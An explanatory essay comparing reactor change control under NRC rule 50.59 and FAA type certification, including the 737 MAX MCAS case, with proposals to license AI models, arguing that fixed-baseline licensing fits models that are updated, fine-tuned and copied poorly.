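# Why licensing a fixed design fits reactors better than AI models that are updated and copied

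## What a reactor licence approves and how an AI model differs

A nuclear reactor licence is a government's permission for a named company to build or run a particular plant at a particular place. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grants it after its staff review a technical description of the plant and the ways it could fail. Since 2023, politicians and AI executives have suggested that governments license the most capable AI models similarly. But a reactor licence approves one described plant, on the assumption that what operates later matches what the regulator reviewed. This kind of approval can be called fixed-artifact licensing. It fits an AI model badly because the developer updates the model often, other firms alter it, anyone who holds the files can copy them, and people keep finding new abilities in it after testing ends.

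### How the licence works

The applicant writes the central document, the safety analysis report. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the final version to describe the plant, state its operating limits, and analyse the safety of its parts and of the plant as a whole. The report covers the core, the cooling and control systems, the containment, the electrical supply and waste handling. It also covers the organisation that will run the plant, staff qualifications and emergency plans.

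An applicant for a reactor licence must calculate the radiation dose that people nearby would receive in a serious accident. The calculation assumes that the plant was running at the highest power it is meant to reach and that radioactive fission products have escaped from the core into the containment building. The applicant then works out the dose from the containment's expected leak rate, the clean-up systems and the local weather. A person on the boundary of the exclusion area, the land immediately around the reactor, must not receive more than 25 rem (0.25 sievert) in any two hours. A person at the outer edge of the wider low-population zone must not receive more than that during the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The result applies only to that power level, containment and site, so the applicant needs a new calculation if the plant is moved or given a leakier containment.

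NRC staff check the application against the regulations and publish their findings in a safety evaluation report, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, has traditionally reviewed every application too. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a new rule that focuses the committee on safety-significant questions, such as those a novel design raises.

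The licence also includes technical specifications, which the NRC must derive from the safety analysis. Some set safety limits on important variables in the reactor. If the plant exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees. Others set the minimum performance of equipment, and they must cover any variable whose value at the start of an accident is assumed in the analysis. For example, if the analysis assumes that the coolant starts below a certain temperature, the operator must keep it below that temperature. The specifications also cover materials and geometric arrangements that would significantly affect safety if altered. Together with the safety analysis report and the licence's other conditions, they form the licensing basis, against which the NRC judges the plant and any change to it.

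Most applicants have gone through two steps. They first apply for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis report, and the NRC must hold a public hearing before issuing the permit. They then apply for an operating licence with the final report, and the NRC holds a hearing only if someone with an interest asks for one. *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, a guide from the Washington think tank Third Way, reports that 98% of operating US plants took this route.

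Since 1989 a company has also been able to have a standard design certified without tying it to a site. eCFR's *Contents of applications; technical information* requires the application to contain enough detail for the NRC to reach a final conclusion on every safety question about the design before certifying it. A utility can then cite the certified design in an application for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation, and the NRC does not reopen the settled questions. A certification now lasts 40 years, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). The NRC slightly extended this reuse of earlier approvals in October 2026, with a rule that lets commercial applicants draw on earlier authorisations of a demonstration reactor by the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

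### Five assumptions behind the licence

The most basic assumption behind a reactor licence is that the operating plant is the one the applicant described. To check this, the NRC requires the holder of a combined licence to carry out the inspections, tests and analyses listed in the licence, and it authorises operation only after verifying that the finished plant meets the acceptance criteria.

Reactors are also few, and their locations are well known. An NRC brochure from the early 2000s counted 103 operating units, and the number is still similar. According to an NRC overview, each US reactor is unique, despite many similarities, and every plant has at least two resident inspectors. Even plans for factory production did not change the scale much. When Offshore Power Systems applied to manufacture floating nuclear plants, the regulations allowed it to build no more than ten under the licence.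 Today's rules provide for manufacturing licences that cover repeated production of one reactor design, but as of July 2026 the NRC had yet to issue one, according to Power Magazine.

Each plant has a licence holder responsible for it. The application has to set out who in the organisation is responsible for what, whether the company is technically qualified, and how it will pay to dismantle the plant. When something goes wrong, the licence holder must notify the NRC, find the cause and keep the records.

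Reactor licensing also rests on the assumption that engineers can list the main hazards in advance, though this assumption holds less firmly than the others. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC added many requirements, including control-room instruments that show unambiguously when the core lacks cooling, direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed, and systems to control hydrogen. The earlier lists evidently had gaps, but the NRC could work out where the new knowledge applied. The eCFR text names each of the six applications then pending, from Duke Power's Perkins station to the floating plants. A regulator that discovers a hazard late is in a much better position if it can locate every machine that might have it.

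Finally, reactors change slowly relative to the time a review takes. A long review is tolerable when the thing reviewed will still exist in much the same form decades later. Renewed operating licences run for 20 years, and in July 2026 the NRC proposed allowing 40. Most of the regulation on what an application must contain has not changed since 1968, according to Power Magazine.

A reactor does not have to be finished when the NRC first approves it, or stay unchanged afterwards. A 1962 rule allows the NRC to issue a construction permit for an incomplete design. The applicant must describe the main design criteria and safety features, have a research programme for any open safety question, and promise to supply the missing information in the final report. The permit approves the safety of a design feature only if the applicant asks for that approval and the NRC includes it in the permit. Plants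 keep changing during construction and operation, under a rule that lets the holder make some changes alone but requires the holder to submit others to the NRC.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, complains that the combined licence can hinder developers who need to change a design during construction, and it wants more flexible licensing routes. The NRC itself now suggests that some of the changes it had to review during construction of Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia may not have mattered for safety.

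The regime allows a plant to change, but it assumes that the licence holder can describe each change and that everyone can compare it with a baseline. An engineer who wants to replace a cooling pump can say which pump, what flow the old and new pumps deliver, and which accident analyses rely on that number. Part 53, the newest licensing route, which the NRC wrote to suit many kinds of reactor, keeps this foundation. eCFR's *Contents of applications for construction permits; technical information* still requires a preliminary report at the construction stage, and its *Contents of applications for operating licenses; technical information* requires a final report describing the facility and its operating limits. Since licensed reactors also change, the useful question about AI is whether anyone can produce a comparable baseline for a model.

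### What an AI model is

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington policy institute, describes them as parameters that scale the signals passing between artificial neurons, and so determine how the network turns an input into an output. Each time a user types something, the software that runs the model uses these numbers in a long series of multiplications and additions.

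Developers set the weights by training. In pre-training, a computer repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous collection of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This produces most of the model's knowledge and general ability, but the resulting model is awkward to use. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using example answers, human ratings and automatically graded tasks, so that the model follows instructions, refuses some requests and gets better at work such as programming. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. The original developer can do it, and so can anyone who has the weights or access to a fine-tuning service from the developer.

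Nobody draws up a parts list during this process. An engineer can point to the component that shuts a reactor down and explain why it works. Nobody can yet reliably do the same for the weights that make a model refuse to help with a cyberattack, although researchers have made some progress in interpreting them. A description of a model therefore consists largely of test results, which record what the model did with particular inputs under particular conditions. This description is a much less complete baseline than a reactor's safety analysis report because it covers only the cases the testers tried.

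The weights are also only part of the system a user interacts with. A provider usually places a system prompt, a standing set of written instructions, ahead of whatever the user types, and can change the model's behaviour by editing it. The provider or an outside developer may also build a scaffold around the model, which is software that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts at a task. A scaffold can enable the system to do new things without any change to the weights. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had spent over six months testing its model GPT-4 before release. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, told the same hearing that OpenAI had released plug-ins for its chatbot within about a month of that release, and that outside developers had soon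 built AutoGPT, which combined direct access to the internet with the ability to write source code.

Companies release models in two main ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers and people use the model over the internet, so the provider can change it for every user at once or switch it off. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and modify the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

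A reactor licence assumes that the reactor in operation matches the applicant's description and that changes are slow relative to review. Both assumptions are weaker for an AI model, because a provider can replace the weights, system prompt or scaffold within days and keep the same product name. The assumption that one holder is responsible for each unit is also weaker, because the firm that fine-tunes a model or builds a scaffold for it often has no relationship with the firm that trained it. Copying makes it less reasonable to assume few units at known sites, since the same file can run on any number of machines unknown to regulators. The assumption that the main hazards can be listed in advance is less reliable too, because people may discover a model's capabilities late, even if nobody has changed the model.

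### Who proposed the comparison, and who rejects it

Senator Lindsey Graham made the comparison to reactor licensing at the 2023 hearing, although people often credit Altman with the proposal to license AI like nuclear power. Altman's opening statement suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability, and did not mention reactors. Graham remarked that nobody can just decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a commission governs how it is built and issues the licence, and asked whether AI tools should be licensed too. Altman replied, "We've been calling for this," and agreed that the agency should be able to take a licence away. Elsewhere in the hearing, Altman did cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent, but it inspects nuclear programmes around the world and does not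 license American power stations.

In June 2023 Lucy Powell of Britain's Labour Party, then in opposition, argued that developers should need a government licence before working on advanced AI. She pointed to Britain's regulation of medicines and nuclear power, according to The Spectator Australia's *Labour’s AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023). That year TIME published an essay titled *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*. The proposals differed in what they would license. Altman spoke of models above a threshold, Graham of "tools", and Powell of developers. This choice hardly matters for a reactor, because its licence ties one company to one plant, but with AI it determines what happens when a company changes its model.

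The proposal then lost support in Washington. According to CSIS, the US government turned towards deregulation and opposed state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Concern returned in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered a government review of models before release, but the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme. Mandatory licensing is still only proposed in bills in Congress.

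IBM's Christina Montgomery objected at the 2023 hearing. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risks are greatest, rather than regulation of the technology as such. When Graham pressed her on whether companies should need a licence to produce these tools, she said that some potentially should. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, said Altman's plan "isn't ready for prime time".

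Horowitz and Kahn (2025) gave the fullest rejection of the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argued, first, that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every sector, while the most consequential use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Second, AI has no excludable input like plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few states can keep from the rest. Third, AI's strategic value grows by degrees, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

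Horowitz and Kahn's real disagreement with Altman is about inputs. Altman told the senators that international standards were workable because of the chip supply chain and America's power over the companies in it. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a handful of firms dominate advanced chips, but they point to large-scale smuggling into China and expect Chinese companies to catch up. They also argue that better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result.

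The paper's argument, though, is about the IAEA and the non-proliferation system, and its three reasons do not apply equally well to domestic licensing. The lack of an excludable input matters less, because a national regulator can bind a company on its own territory without controlling any scarce material. It does matter once the weights are public, since, as the paper notes, people can easily download, copy and modify open models. The argument from generality still applies, because it is hard to write the accident chapter for a product that people use for so many purposes. The third reason, that strategic value comes by degrees, makes it harder to choose a threshold for licensing but has little bearing on what happens after approval. The paper does not reject regulatory approval as such, and it recommends the US Food and Drug Administration as one of its institutional models. The FDA approves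 medicines on the basis of a described product, and it too would have to decide what to do when the product changes.

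## How changes to a licensed reactor are controlled

Staff at a nuclear plant regularly replace valves, rewrite procedures and install new instruments, and the NRC does not review every job beforehand. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which changes a licence holder may make without the NRC's prior approval. The rule dates from 1962, and the NRC rewrote its criteria in 1999. Under the rule, the holder compares each proposed change with the plant's safety analysis report, including all updates since the NRC issued the licence.

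### From proposal to decision

The holder first checks whether 50.59 governs the change. According to the NRC inspection manual chapter *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), other regulations set their own tests for changes to the security plan, the emergency plan and the quality assurance programme, and those tests take priority. A change to the technical specifications always needs a licence amendment, because they are part of the licence.

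The holder next screens the proposed change to decide whether it needs a full evaluation. The current rule, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling it, or an evaluation showing that the plant will perform it. A design function is a job that the safety analysis report assigns to a piece of equipment, such as delivering a certain flow of water within a certain time. Replacing a valve with an equivalent one alters no design function, so the holder can screen it out. A change needs a full evaluation if it has any adverse effect, however small, or if the holder is unsure of its effect.

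The holder may have to check a change to equipment that the report does not name. For example, the report may not mention a pump's bearings, but it does describe what the pump must deliver, so the holder has to check whether new bearings would affect that. The NRC manual warns inspectors that a word search of the report might miss such indirect effects.

In the evaluation, the holder applies the eight criteria in paragraph (c)(2) of the rule. The holder needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

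1. make an accident that the report analyses more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. increase the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally;
4. increase the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally;
5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not analyse;
6. make possible an equipment malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
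7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel or the containment building;
8. depart from the methods of calculation that the report used to establish the design or analyse its safety.

The holder has to pass each criterion separately, so a change that makes an accident less harmful but more frequent can still need an amendment. The eighth criterion prevents the holder from getting a better result just by switching to a more favourable calculation method. The holder can revise a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and can use a different method if the NRC has already approved it for that use.

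If the change meets none of the criteria, the holder may make it without approval, but must write down the reasons, keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. Inspectors can then check the reasoning. If the change meets even one criterion, the holder must apply for a licence amendment under section 50.90 and wait for the NRC's decision before putting the change into effect. In *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice announcing the revised rule, the NRC accepted that a holder could sometimes install and test new equipment while the application was pending. The holder does so at its own risk, since the NRC may refuse to allow the equipment's use.

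### What counts as a minimal increase

Before 1999 the rule made no allowance for minimal increases. A holder needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", if a new type of accident or malfunction might become possible, or if the change reduced a margin of safety underlying the technical specifications. The rule called any such change an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC dropped the term because it confused whether a change was safe with whether the agency had to review it, and a safe change could still require review.

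The old wording had also caused disputes in practice, because NRC staff and licence holders interpreted it differently (NRC, 1997). Many plants relied on industry guidelines from 1989, which the staff could not endorse because parts of them, including how they treated increases in probability, did not match the rule. In March 1998 the commissioners told the staff to clarify the rule and allow minimal increases.

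The commissioners then asked for a clearer definition of "minimal". The Nuclear Energy Institute discussed the problem with the NRC's staff in March 1999. *Revisions to Requirements of 10 CFR Parts 50 and 72* (Travers, 1999), a memo from the agency's senior staff official to the commissioners, reports that the institute concluded it could not be more definite than its existing guidance, NEI 96-07. The NRC endorsed a revised version of NEI 96-07 in 2000, and license holders still use it.

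For frequency and likelihood, the test still depends largely on engineering judgement. When the NRC licensed today's plants, its staff sorted accidents into broad classes, such as those likely to happen once in the life of a plant and those not expected at all. A small shift within a class would not have changed the decision to grant the licence. To count as more than minimal, an increase must be discernible and attributable to the change. A change that moves an accident into a more frequent class always needs approval, but because the classes are wide, a change that keeps it in the same class may still need approval. A change is more than minimal if it puts more stress on a pipe than the engineering code allows or breaks a commitment to keep redundant equipment separate.

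For consequences, which here means radiation dose, there is a numerical test. The increase must satisfy

new dose − old dose ≤ 0.1 × (legal limit − old dose),

and the new total must also stay within the guideline that NRC reviewers use for that kind of accident. The NRC manual gives worked examples. The first three in the table concern the dose to the thyroid of a person at the site boundary, for which the legal limit in the examples is 300 rem. The last concerns the whole-body dose to control-room staff, with a limit of 5 rem.

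| Accident | Dose before and after (rem) | Increase | A tenth of the gap to the limit | Ceiling on the total | Needs approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling | 50 → 70 | 20 | 25 | 75 | No |
| Fuel handling | 25 → 65 | 40 | 27.5 | 75 | Yes |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 25 → 29 | 4 | 27.5 | 30 | No |
| Loss of coolant | 4 → 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | Yes |

The second change needs approval, even though it leaves the plant with a lower dose than the first, because the test is how much of the existing margin a change uses. The rule also limits gradual erosion of the margin, because the holder compares each new change with the report as modified by earlier changes. A plant that went from 50 to 75 rem in one step would have used its whole allowance for that accident, apart from differences of about 0.1 rem, which the NRC treats as calculation error.

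### When the regulator wants the change

A holder has to show that its own change does very little harm. When the NRC wants to impose a change, which it calls a backfit, a separate rule applies. Under 10 CFR 50.109, the agency must generally show that the change would substantially increase the protection of public health and safety, and that this increase justifies the cost. The NRC can skip this test when it finds a change necessary for adequate protection of the public, or for compliance with requirements that already apply.

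The industry defends this protection. When the NRC revised 50.59, a law firm acting for the Nuclear Backfitting and Reform Group called the agency's backfit analysis "very weak", partly because it made no finding of a substantial increase in protection. Travers reported that the staff then recommended a different justification, arguing that the revision was not a backfit because it only relaxed the rule or clarified existing practice.

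Plants that use a certified standard design have a further layer of control, because the certification divides the design description into tiers. Holders can change much of the detailed Tier 2 material through a process that includes the 50.59 criteria, but departing from the Tier 1 description has required an exemption. The changes at Vogtle Units 3 and 4 that may not have mattered for safety were departures from Tier 1, and the NRC has found that some applications put more into Tier 1 than necessary, according to Power Magazine. Builders have to ask for permission more often when the regulator fixes more detail in the baseline.

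The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would loosen these controls. Holders could make some Tier 1 departures without an exemption, and the NRC could no longer order a change to a certified design merely to increase standardisation. The proposal responds to a May 2025 executive order that directed the agency to set stringent thresholds for demanding design changes once construction is under way.

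### Replacing an analogue control with a digital one

Software changes were hard to handle under the 50.59 process long before anyone suggested licensing AI models. Suppose a plant has two emergency cooling pumps, each with its own analogue controller, and the licence holder wants to replace both controllers with digital ones that run the same program.

At the screening stage, the holder has to consider how a change affects operators as well as equipment. If the new display makes an operator slower to respond, that generally counts as an adverse effect. It may not if the safety analysis report specifies a response time and the operator still meets it. NEI 96-07 originally required a full evaluation of every change in how operators interact with equipment, but the NRC now accepts that some can be screened out.

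The harder problem is the sixth criterion, which covers malfunctions with a different result. A worn part in one analogue controller stops one pump, and the other keeps running. The safety analysis relies on this when it assumes a single failure. But if both controllers run the same program, they contain the same errors. If an unusual combination of readings triggers one, both controllers may fail at once, and the second pump provides no protection. Engineers call this a software common-cause failure.

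The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Regulatory Guide 1.187, Revision 3, 2021) endorses the industry's method for handling such cases, with some clarifications. The license holder can use a qualitative assessment of the new equipment to try to show that a common-cause failure is sufficiently unlikely. The NRC accepts only one piece of guidance, a supplement it issued in 2018, as a technical basis for this conclusion.

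If the possibility remains, the holder checks two conditions. The basic assumptions behind the existing analysis of malfunctions must still hold, including the assumption of a single failure. The plant must also still meet every acceptance criterion in the existing safety analysis, such as a maximum pressure. If either condition fails, the holder must apply for an amendment. In the pump example, a shared error violates the single-failure assumption, so the holder needs an amendment unless it can show that such an error is unlikely enough.

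The NRC adds that the holder must take the acceptance criteria from the plant's own safety analysis report or licensing basis, not from the regulations or another document, because 50.59 requires a comparison with the results in the report. If the criteria are not clearly identifiable there, the holder cannot make the comparison.

The NRC took a long time to reach this position. It first endorsed guidance on digital replacements in 1995 and a new version in 2002. Inspectors then found that some license holders were performing and documenting the evaluations inconsistently. The 2018 supplement followed, with further revisions in 2020 and 2021. All this work concerned control software that engineers write to a specification, for equipment whose job the safety analysis report already describes.

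### When the licence rests on a risk model

The eight criteria also depend on how the applicant made the original safety case. The older approach analyses a chosen set of accidents with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. A probabilistic risk assessment instead considers many chains of failures and estimates how often each would occur and how bad it would be. It can combine these estimates into a single figure, such as the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core.

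In 1999 the commissioners declined to let license holders use changes in core damage frequency as the basis for a 50.59 evaluation. The rule concerned particular accidents, while core damage frequency also covered severe accidents that the designers had not planned for. A single figure could also hide a trade-off, such as an accident becoming rarer while a safety system became less reliable.

Some developers of new reactors not cooled by ordinary water now base much more of their licensing case on probabilistic assessment. NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026), the June notice announcing Regulatory Guide 1.261, says the 50.59 criteria "may not readily apply" to these plants. The guide endorses alternative criteria from the Nuclear Energy Institute that suit the newer kind of safety analysis report. A holder who wants to use them must request any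 necessary exemption from 50.59.

The July 2026 proposal would let licence holders at other plants use risk figures to show that an increase in accident frequency or malfunction likelihood is no more than minimal. Holders could also change their calculation methods more freely if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking their models and measuring the uncertainty in the results. The NRC would then review how holders establish that a model is credible, instead of reviewing each model. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commission might review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine.

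Even for reactors, the NRC needs different change criteria when the baseline takes a different form. A regulator of AI models would have to choose a baseline before it could write such criteria.

### A model update under the eight criteria

Suppose a company post-trains its hosted chatbot again so that it writes better code and refuses fewer harmless requests. The product keeps its name, and the company wants to know whether it needs approval to release the new version.

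Screening would exempt very few updates of this kind from full evaluation. The NRC expects a license holder to evaluate unrelated changes separately, but the company cannot cleanly divide its update into a coding part and a refusal part, because training for both adjusts the same weights. It also cannot tell from the training plan that nothing else will get worse. A reactor license holder in that position has to carry out the full evaluation.

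The first four criteria compare the change with accidents and malfunctions that the safety analysis report has already evaluated. A developer may have test results and a list of dangerous uses, but these are not evaluated accidents, each with a sequence of events and a calculated harm. If no accidents or malfunctions had been evaluated, the first four criteria would never apply, because there would be none for an update to make more frequent or more harmful. The fifth and sixth would apply to almost every update, because any credible accident or malfunction would be one that had not been evaluated. Meeting one criterion is enough to require approval, so the developer would need it for practically every update.

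A regulator could require a list of failures, which might include the chatbot helping a user break into a computer network or deleting a customer's files during a task. The company would then need to know how often each failure happened before the update. It can give both versions the same thousand test requests and count the failures, but the rate in actual use also depends on who the users are and what they try. An increase might come from a new group of users rather than from the update. The dose test is even harder to copy because it needs a legal limit and a current value in the same unit, and there is no equivalent of the rem for measuring help with a cyberattack.

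The second criterion works better for safeguards outside the model. If the company uses a separate filter to block certain requests, it can run the old and new filters through the same test and count how many of those requests each one misses. Replacing the filter is then fairly similar to replacing a controller. The sixth criterion is less encouraging, because every copy of the model has the same weights, so a prompt that defeats one copy will probably defeat the others. A company that uses a second copy to check the first has much the same problem as the plant with two identical pump controllers.

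For the seventh criterion, the regulator would need a counterpart to the design limits on a reactor's barriers. It could set a maximum score on a test of some dangerous skill, although a test score is a much less direct measure than the pressure inside a containment building. The eighth criterion would apply whenever the company replaced its tests, which it has to do as models become too capable for them. The company could run the old and new tests on the same model and check whether the results were essentially the same, much as a reactor engineer compares two methods of calculation.

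The most serious gap is that no description of an AI model lets anyone work out how it will behave. An engineer can put a new pump's flow into the accident calculation and find out how hot the fuel would get, but nobody can calculate a model's behaviour from a list of altered weights. A reactor licence holder also saves much work under 50.59 because most changes leave most of the safety analysis intact. After updating a model, a company has to repeat its tests to find out which earlier results still hold.

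## How changes to certified aircraft are controlled

A reactor licence covers one plant, but an aircraft manufacturer may build thousands of copies of a single design. Airlines in many countries fly them, and independent companies modify them. In these respects, airliners resemble AI models more closely than reactors do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, handles the large number of aircraft by approving the design once and then approving each aircraft separately.

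### Approving a design and approving an aircraft

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of a design. The U.S. Code requires the agency to issue one when it is satisfied with the aircraft's design, manufacture and performance and finds that the aircraft meets the minimum safety standards. The rules are in Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, which has separate procedures for design approvals, production approvals (which cover the factory) and airworthiness certificates, according to eCFR's *Applicability and definitions*.

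An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft. Before issuing it, the FAA must find that the aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. If a mechanic later fits an unapproved part, that aircraft no longer matches the design, but the type certificate and all the other aircraft are unaffected. An error in the design itself, however, is present in every aircraft of the type.

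### Routes for changing a design

eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor design change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A new sign in the cabin would normally be minor, and a new engine is major. A company can get a minor change approved by any method the FAA accepts, before sending the agency any data.

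An applicant for a major change must supply data that describe the change and support its safety. The applicant must also show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the applicable requirements, explain how it showed this, and sign a statement of compliance. A manufacturer that holds the type certificate can ask the FAA to amend it. eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* instead requires an application for a new certificate when a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning.

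A company that does not hold the type certificate must instead apply for a supplemental type certificate. A firm that converts passenger aircraft into freighters, for example, applies for one to cover the new cargo door and floor. Anyone may apply, including the original manufacturer, which can do so instead of amending its own certificate. According to eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, the supplemental certificate consists of the FAA's approval of the change and the existing type certificate. The applicant therefore does not have to prove again that the rest of the aircraft is safe.

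The applicant needs to know a good deal about the original design. To show that a cargo door is safe, for example, the applicant's engineers must work out how the surrounding structure carries loads once they have cut a hole in it. The rules on supplemental certificates do not require the manufacturer to hand over its drawings or calculations, so an applicant may have to buy them or reconstruct what it needs by measuring and testing an aircraft. The U.S. Code (2019) requires the FAA to keep the engineering data it possesses for certificates that have been inactive for three years or more.

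The holder of the supplemental certificate remains responsible for the modification. It must give owners maintenance instructions for the altered parts, report certain failures to the FAA, and give written permission to anyone it allows to use the certificate to alter an aircraft. The original manufacturer remains responsible for its own design, and the operator for keeping the aircraft airworthy.

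### Which standards a changed design must meet

Safety standards for aircraft become stricter over time, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep modifying an old design instead of certifying a new one. The FAA adopted the present changed product rule, section 21.101, to address this. In *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), the agency explained that manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more often making multiple changes to old ones.

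The default is that a change must meet the standards in force on the date of the application. An applicant can use an older version of a standard in three situations:

- the FAA finds that the change is not significant;
- the change does not affect the area in question;
- the change does affect the area, but meeting the current standard would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety.

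Even then, the applicant generally cannot go back to a version older than the one in the existing type certificate.

A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider earlier design changes when it judges significance, which should prevent a manufacturer from splitting a large redesign into small steps. If a novel feature falls outside the existing standards, the agency can write special conditions for it. An application for a large airliner stays valid for five years, so the manufacturer knows which standards apply while it develops the change.

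If a manufacturer put a larger engine on a design from the 1990s, the engine, its mountings and the part of the wing that carries them would normally have to meet today's standards. The rear doors could stay under the old standards if the FAA agreed that the engine did not affect them. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency replaced the words "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change" because applicants were supposed to evaluate the change and its effects, not recertify the whole aircraft.

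### Orders to fix aircraft already in service

The FAA can also require changes after aircraft have entered service. It does this through airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders to inspect, repair, modify or restrict aircraft of a given design. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and finds that the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design, so a fault in one aircraft can justify an order covering thousands.

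The aircraft's operator must comply with a directive, and each flight without the required work is a separate violation. A directive applies even if someone has modified the part of the aircraft it covers. If the modification prevents the operator from doing the work as described, the operator must propose another method and get the FAA's approval. If the FAA decides that the design itself must change, the manufacturer must submit a correction for approval when the FAA requests it, then make the details available to all operators.

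US agencies must normally invite public comments before making a rule. In an emergency, the FAA can skip this step and send an airworthiness directive straight to the known owners and operators, who must comply from the date they receive it. The FAA later publishes the directive in the Federal Register, which makes it binding on anyone who didn't receive it directly.

A directive identifies the affected aircraft by model and, where necessary, by serial number, part number or configuration, which the owner can compare with the aircraft's records. US operating rules require the owner or operator to keep a record of the status of every applicable directive and the method of compliance, so an inspector or a later buyer can check it.

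### How a flight-control function grew on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX under an amendment to an existing type certificate, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff.

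The new aircraft had larger engines in a different position, which affected its handling. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with that of earlier 737s. MCAS was software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

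Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and for conditions that airline pilots rarely meet. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked how the aircraft handled near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly.

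This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

A review by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the MCAS redesign but key certification engineers did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Some of the final flight tests in late 2016 used the older, weaker version of MCAS because Boeing was still updating it, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. On the morning that Boeing's managers approved the redesign, its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, unaware of the redesign, agreed. The House committee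 could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the committee that it had informed the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded system in test flights. But the committee found notes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it externally as an addition to an existing system. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* quotes the inspector general's later finding that the FAA depends on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and that Boeing had not identified MCAS as one.

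The FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification of the 737 MAX's flight control system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It found that the rule worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or how pilots would respond. Boeing had presented each change and the areas it affected separately, and had done several of the failure analyses on individual subsystems without analysing the whole aircraft.

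This approach missed the angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside "the change and areas affected by the change". But MCAS relied on their readings, so a sensor fault that pilots could have handled on an earlier 737 could now move the stabiliser. The panel recommended that the FAA also examine areas that affect a change, and assume the whole aircraft is affected until the applicant shows otherwise. It also found that the guidance on when a change is large enough to need a new type certificate concentrated on structure and did not treat software changes as substantial.

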